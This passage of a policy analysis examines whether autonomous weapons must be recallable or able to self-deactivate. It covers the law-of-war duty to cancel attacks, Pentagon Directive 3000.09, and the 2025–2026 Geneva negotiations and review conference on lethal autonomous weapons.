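The rule that an attack must be cancelled when a mistake becomes apparent does not specify to whom it must be apparent. Legal duties fall on people and states, not machines, as governments provisionally agreed in the *Rolling text* (2025) of the Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE on LAWS). If a drone's camera picks up a school bus and nobody receives the picture, the mistake has not become apparent to anyone who could cancel the attack. An army that sees less of what its weapons do would therefore have fewer occasions to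 cancel an attack.

It is also unclear what counts as one attack when a drone patrols for 20 hours. If the whole patrol is one attack, the duty to cancel lasts from launch to landing. If each firing is a separate attack, it is hard to see how a person could take the required precautions before each one without contact with the drone.

### When nobody can cancel

The duty to cancel can be read as lasting only while cancelling is possible. When the United Kingdom joined the protocol in 1998, it declared that the duty covers only people with "the authority and practical possibility" to cancel or suspend the attack. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the Geneva Conventions, says the customary version of the rule requires doing "everything feasible" to cancel.

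The best argument for this reading is that armies lawfully fire shells they cannot call back. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the Geneva talks, Finland's delegate points out that every weapon has a point of no return. But under this reading, an army could avoid the duty to stop a weapon by building it without an antenna to receive the order.

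The other reading closes this gap through the duties that apply to the decision to launch. Article 57(2)(a) requires people who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target and to take all feasible precautions in choosing their weapons and methods. A commander who picks a weapon that nobody can reach after launch would then have to take stricter precautions beforehand, for example by checking the area just before launch, setting a shorter time limit or choosing a smaller search area.

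A check before launch becomes less reliable the longer the weapon flies. If civilians enter an empty target area at random, on average once every two hours, the chance that some have arrived within t hours of the check is 1 − e^(−t/2).

| Time between check and attack | Chance that civilians have arrived |
|---|---|
| Half a minute (an artillery shell) | 0.4% |
| 4.5 minutes (the HARM missile) | 4% |
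| 30 minutes | 22% |
| 2.5 hours (the Harpy) | 71% |

The arrival rate in the table is invented, and an attack does not become unlawful just because a civilian is nearby. But the table shows why a check that is good enough for a shell may be nearly useless for a weapon that searches for hours. Such a weapon needs to be used where civilians seldom go, or people need some way to act on new information.

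The two readings are compatible, because a commander may have no duty to cancel an attack that nobody can stop, yet may have acted unlawfully by launching it. If an army has both fibre-optic drones and drones without antennas, and either could do the job, the planner would need a good reason to send the drone that nobody could stop. Range, weight and cost could count as reasons, because what is feasible depends partly on military considerations. The duty to take precautions therefore doesn't ban weapons without a link, but makes their use harder to justify as the flight gets longer and the area more crowded.

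### What the Pentagon requires

Directive 3000.09, which the US Department of Defense reissued in January 2023, sets American policy on autonomous weapons. It requires designs that leave commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment" over any use of force. It does not require a permanent link or a kill switch on every weapon, but several of its rules concern stopping:

- A weapon must complete its engagements within a time and area consistent with what its commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must terminate the engagement or obtain more input from the operator before continuing.
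- The controls must give trained operators clear procedures for activating and deactivating the system's functions.
- If a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed vehicle loses communications, it must not select and engage targets that an authorised operator had not already selected.

A weapon can meet the time and area limits in U.S. Defense Department Directive 3000.09 without a communications link. A drone with no receiver cannot get further input from an operator, so it has to end the engagement when it reaches its limit. The 2012 version of the directive mentioned only time, and the 2023 version added geographic area.

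The rule on lost communications prevents a remotely piloted drone from becoming an autonomous weapon when an enemy jams it, but it does not prohibit a weapon that the Pentagon has approved as autonomous from continuing to choose targets after losing communications. The main safeguard for that weapon is a review by senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for urgent military need, and some defensive systems that operators supervise are exempt.

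The Pentagon had already adopted a broader commitment in February 2020, when it made "governable" one of its five ethical principles for artificial intelligence. The principle requires "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". An advisory board had proposed including "human or automated" disengagement, but the Pentagon left those words out. The principle therefore does not specify whether a person must be able to stop the system or whether the system may stop itself.

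In one respect, the principle requires more than a time limit. It requires a response to bad behaviour, and a drone with only a clock would struggle to comply because a clock ends the mission whether or not anything has gone wrong. But a person or an onboard monitor still has to detect the behaviour, and the principle does not cover a weapon that works as intended after a ceasefire has made its mission wrong.

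### The rewrite ordered in June 2026

These rules may be changing. A presidential memorandum of early June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days, until early September, to update its policy on autonomy in weapons, according to a Bloomberg report carried in Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*. The reporting on the order does not show whether the Pentagon has published a new directive, or whether one would retain the rules on time, area and lost communications.

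The same Bloomberg report, carried by NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, describes an April 2026 revision of the military's targeting doctrine. The revised doctrine envisages a move from systems in which a person initiates actions to ones in which AI does so "with human monitoring", and adds that future warfare may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself.

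If people move from starting attacks to monitoring them, their main form of control would be the ability to stop an attack, so a working communications link would become more important.

A weapon's label decides which lost-communications rule applies to it, but people disagree about what "autonomous weapons" means. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the Pentagon's existing definitions. The label is hard to settle for a drone that a pilot flies until the signal drops and that then finds its own targets. If the Pentagon classified the drone by how it normally flies, it would be semi-autonomous, and its behaviour after losing the signal would break the rule for that category. Classifying it by what it can do would make it autonomous, and it would then need senior approval.

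### What "and/or" permits

The Geneva group works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Under its draft of 18 December 2025, states should ensure that autonomous weapons can be deactivated "in a timely manner and/or" have a built-in mechanism to destroy, deactivate or neutralise themselves. Because of the "and/or", a state can meet this requirement with the built-in mechanism alone, without being able to recall the weapon.

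| Design | Meets the clause? | Can anyone recall it? |
|---|---|---|
| Receiver for stop orders, no built-in mechanism | Yes, if it can stop in time | Yes, while the link works |
| Self-destruct timer, no receiver | Yes | No |
| Both | Yes | Yes, while the link works |
| Neither | No | No |

This flexibility makes sense because a timer works under jamming and a receiver may not, so a clause that required a receiver could rule out the safer design for a short flight. But the clause does not specify what must trigger the self-destruct mechanism, or when. The Molniya that Ukraine shot down in July had a circuit to blow it up if someone opened its cover. Under a literal reading of the clause, that circuit is a self-destruct mechanism, although it would never have ended an attack.

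Other parts of the draft narrow this loophole by calling for limits on target types, duration, area and the number of engagements, and for confining each weapon to a defined perimeter. The draft also prohibits using a weapon if nobody can anticipate and limit its effects in an attack as the law requires. A drone with only an anti-tampering charge would probably fail these tests. However, most of the measures are worded with "should", and the group had agreed to the text only provisionally.

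### The argument over the clause

In the last week of talks, the United States objected to the words "in a timely manner". According to the United Nations transcript, it argued that the law of war does not set abstract time limits on weapons. It proposed that states take measures "to the extent feasible" to neutralise or deactivate a weapon that no longer serves its military purpose, which follows the wording of the convention's protocol on mines. A weapon guarding a strait for a week may serve its purpose throughout, so a fixed time limit could be wrong for it.

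That test fits the end of a mission better than a fault in the middle of one. The American delegation proposed a separate measure that would let people redirect, suspend or cancel an engagement after launch, again to the extent feasible. The delegation considered deactivation and intervention sometimes impossible, but it regarded a responsible chain of command, an assessment of the expected effects and measures to limit civilian harm as always necessary, and it thought the draft's word "can" was too weak for the last of these.

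China asked for softer wording that would have developers build in deactivation and self-destruction "as needed". Its delegate pointed out that some small weapons deactivate automatically when they lose their connection. These weapons stop by default, so a separate kill switch would add little. But "as needed" would also let a developer decide that a weapon needed neither deactivation nor self-destruction.

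The ICRC wanted the measures to be compulsory. It argued that they were already a bare minimum, since the draft set no maximum time or area, and that armed forces already use such limits. It also noted that the word "can" in the clause requires only the ability to deactivate a weapon and does not oblige anyone to deactivate it. This is a strong reply to the complaint that the clause would restrict commanders' choices.

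The ICRC supports binding rules on autonomous weapons, but it holds that people must control a weapon's effects in a particular attack, not necessarily the weapon itself. Its position is therefore less demanding about communication links than a requirement to control the weapon would be. It would also restrict autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, and exclude objects that become targets only because of their use or location. A tank is unlikely to become a civilian object while the weapon is in flight, but a house that soldiers occupied in the morning may hold a family by the afternoon. This restriction would reduce the need for recall, provided the weapon's recognition system can distinguish tanks from civilian vehicles such as tractors.

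The draft no longer included a limit on the number of engagements. The ICRC, Nigeria and Norway wanted the limit restored, while Denmark welcomed its removal. Norway suggested that a weapon should need fresh authorisation after a set number of engagements. If the weapon had a communications link, a person would decide each time it reached the limit whether it could continue. Without a link, it would have to stop at that point.

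### Whether someone must always be able to step in

The sharpest disagreement was over an Irish proposal that people "retain the capacity" to give effect to their judgment throughout a weapon's operation. Singapore replied that this seemed to require constant human control, which would contradict the idea of autonomy and be impossible in air defence, where threats arrive within seconds. Finland agreed that the proposal implied too much and added that the weapon's software could abort an attack even when no person could. However, software can abort an attack because of an error only if it can detect that error.

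Norway instead read the proposal to mean that when the law requires a judgment, people must be able to apply it to the weapon at that moment. A decision before activation may be enough for a short attack, but Article 57 also requires "constant care", and circumstances can change during a long one. This reading seems the most workable because the need for a link to the weapon then depends on how long the weapon operates and how quickly its surroundings change.

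Pakistan saw the dispute as a question of what giving effect to a judgment requires. If it requires only that personnel act with care, a diligent commander has done enough, whatever the weapon can do. Capacity means actually being able to act, and a commander whose drones have no receivers cannot stop them, however careful that commander is.

Sri Lanka went furthest, arguing that timely deactivation requires real-time control. It said that allowing "indirect" control would create a loophole, because programming a weapon before its mission could then count as control. The best argument for a permanent link is that without one, people can't respond to events nobody foresaw, such as a surrender, a ceasefire or a crowd in the target area. Requiring a link would also be a simple standard, because an inspector can more easily check whether a drone has an antenna than whether its software will keep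 it within a limit.

Yet under a strict requirement, any enemy with a jammer could make a weapon's continued use unlawful. The requirement would also forbid fast missile defences from firing by themselves unless supervision alone counted as control. Sri Lanka itself acknowledged the practical difficulties and welcomed efforts to find a compromise.

Just before the group adopted its report, Türkiye said it understood "control and human judgment" not to require "constant direct human control" at every phase of a weapon's use, according to the United Nations transcript. It also wanted to allow autonomous functions that a person had authorised beforehand, including navigation and self-protection. Navigation is its best example, because requiring constant control could make it unlawful for a drone to fly itself home after losing its link. Self-protection is harder to defend, since two weapons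 that return fire automatically can trigger each other when no operator can reach them.

Israel similarly argued that people can exercise judgment through a weapon's design and mission plan, and it wanted the measures to be practical tools rather than requirements. Russia saw no convincing case for any new restrictions. At a preparatory meeting the week after the report's adoption, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the Russian delegate argued that existing law already applies fully and that these weapons could reduce the harm of war. Russia accepts that humans must keep control but wants each state to decide how.

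The Russian argument has some merit. States fight with very different weapons, and a more accurate weapon may spare civilians even if nobody can recall it. But if each state defines control for itself, other states have no common standard for objecting to a drone without a receiver. Ukrainian investigators have reported that Russia uses such drones.

### The report of September 2026

The group adopted its report on 4 September 2026. According to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the report defines these weapons by whether they can identify, select and engage a target without intervention by a human operator. A drone with both a piloted and an autonomous mode would therefore count even while its link to the operator is working.

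The definition distinguishes a category of targets from a specific group that people have picked out. The chair explained before adoption that a weapon still counts if people choose only a category and the software finds objects within it. In a case like the strike on Zaporizhzhia, a drone whose software looked for any propane tanks would fall under the definition, but one sent against a particular station that its operators had identified might not.

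The clause on deactivation probably survived in some form. When the chair presented a revised draft on 3 September, he mentioned no change to it, according to the United Nations transcript of that session. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) lists what the group cut under pressure from states including Russia and the United States, and deactivation is not on the list. Türkiye's statement implies that the measures are in paragraph 36 of the final report. But none of these accounts quotes the final clause, and Austria complained that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute. Readers would need to check the report, document CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, to confirm whether the clause still contains "and/or" and "in a timely manner".

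The December draft had required states to take the measures into account during design and development. According to Human Rights Watch, the final text no longer refers to those stages. This cut matters for recall regardless of what happened to the clause, because a commander can shorten a mission or choose a smaller area on the day of an attack, but cannot add a receiver to a drone that left the factory without one. Some law still applies at the design stage, since Article 36 of Additional Protocol I obliges its parties to review whether new weapons would be lawful, but that article does not mention recall.

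The report also creates no new obligations by itself. Türkiye put on record that the word "must" in the text refers only to duties each state already has. The group recommended that the treaty's parties endorse the elements and decide how to continue at their Review Conference in November.

### The conference of November 2026

By September, before the conference, 76 states had backed negotiations on binding rules. Of these, 70 were parties to the convention, a majority of its members. Brazil, Austria and five other countries formally proposed such negotiations, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach. The convention works by consensus, so a single party can block a decision.

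The conference ended on 21 November with a compromise. Anews reported that the expert group has two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" and said that a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC regretted that states had not agreed to negotiate one immediately. It wants a treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and restricts the rest.

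The delay matters because armies are buying and modifying these weapons now. If the instrument requires a way to deactivate them, states will have to decide whether the requirement also applies to drones already in storage. The mine rules are one precedent, since they gave states extra time to bring existing stocks into compliance.
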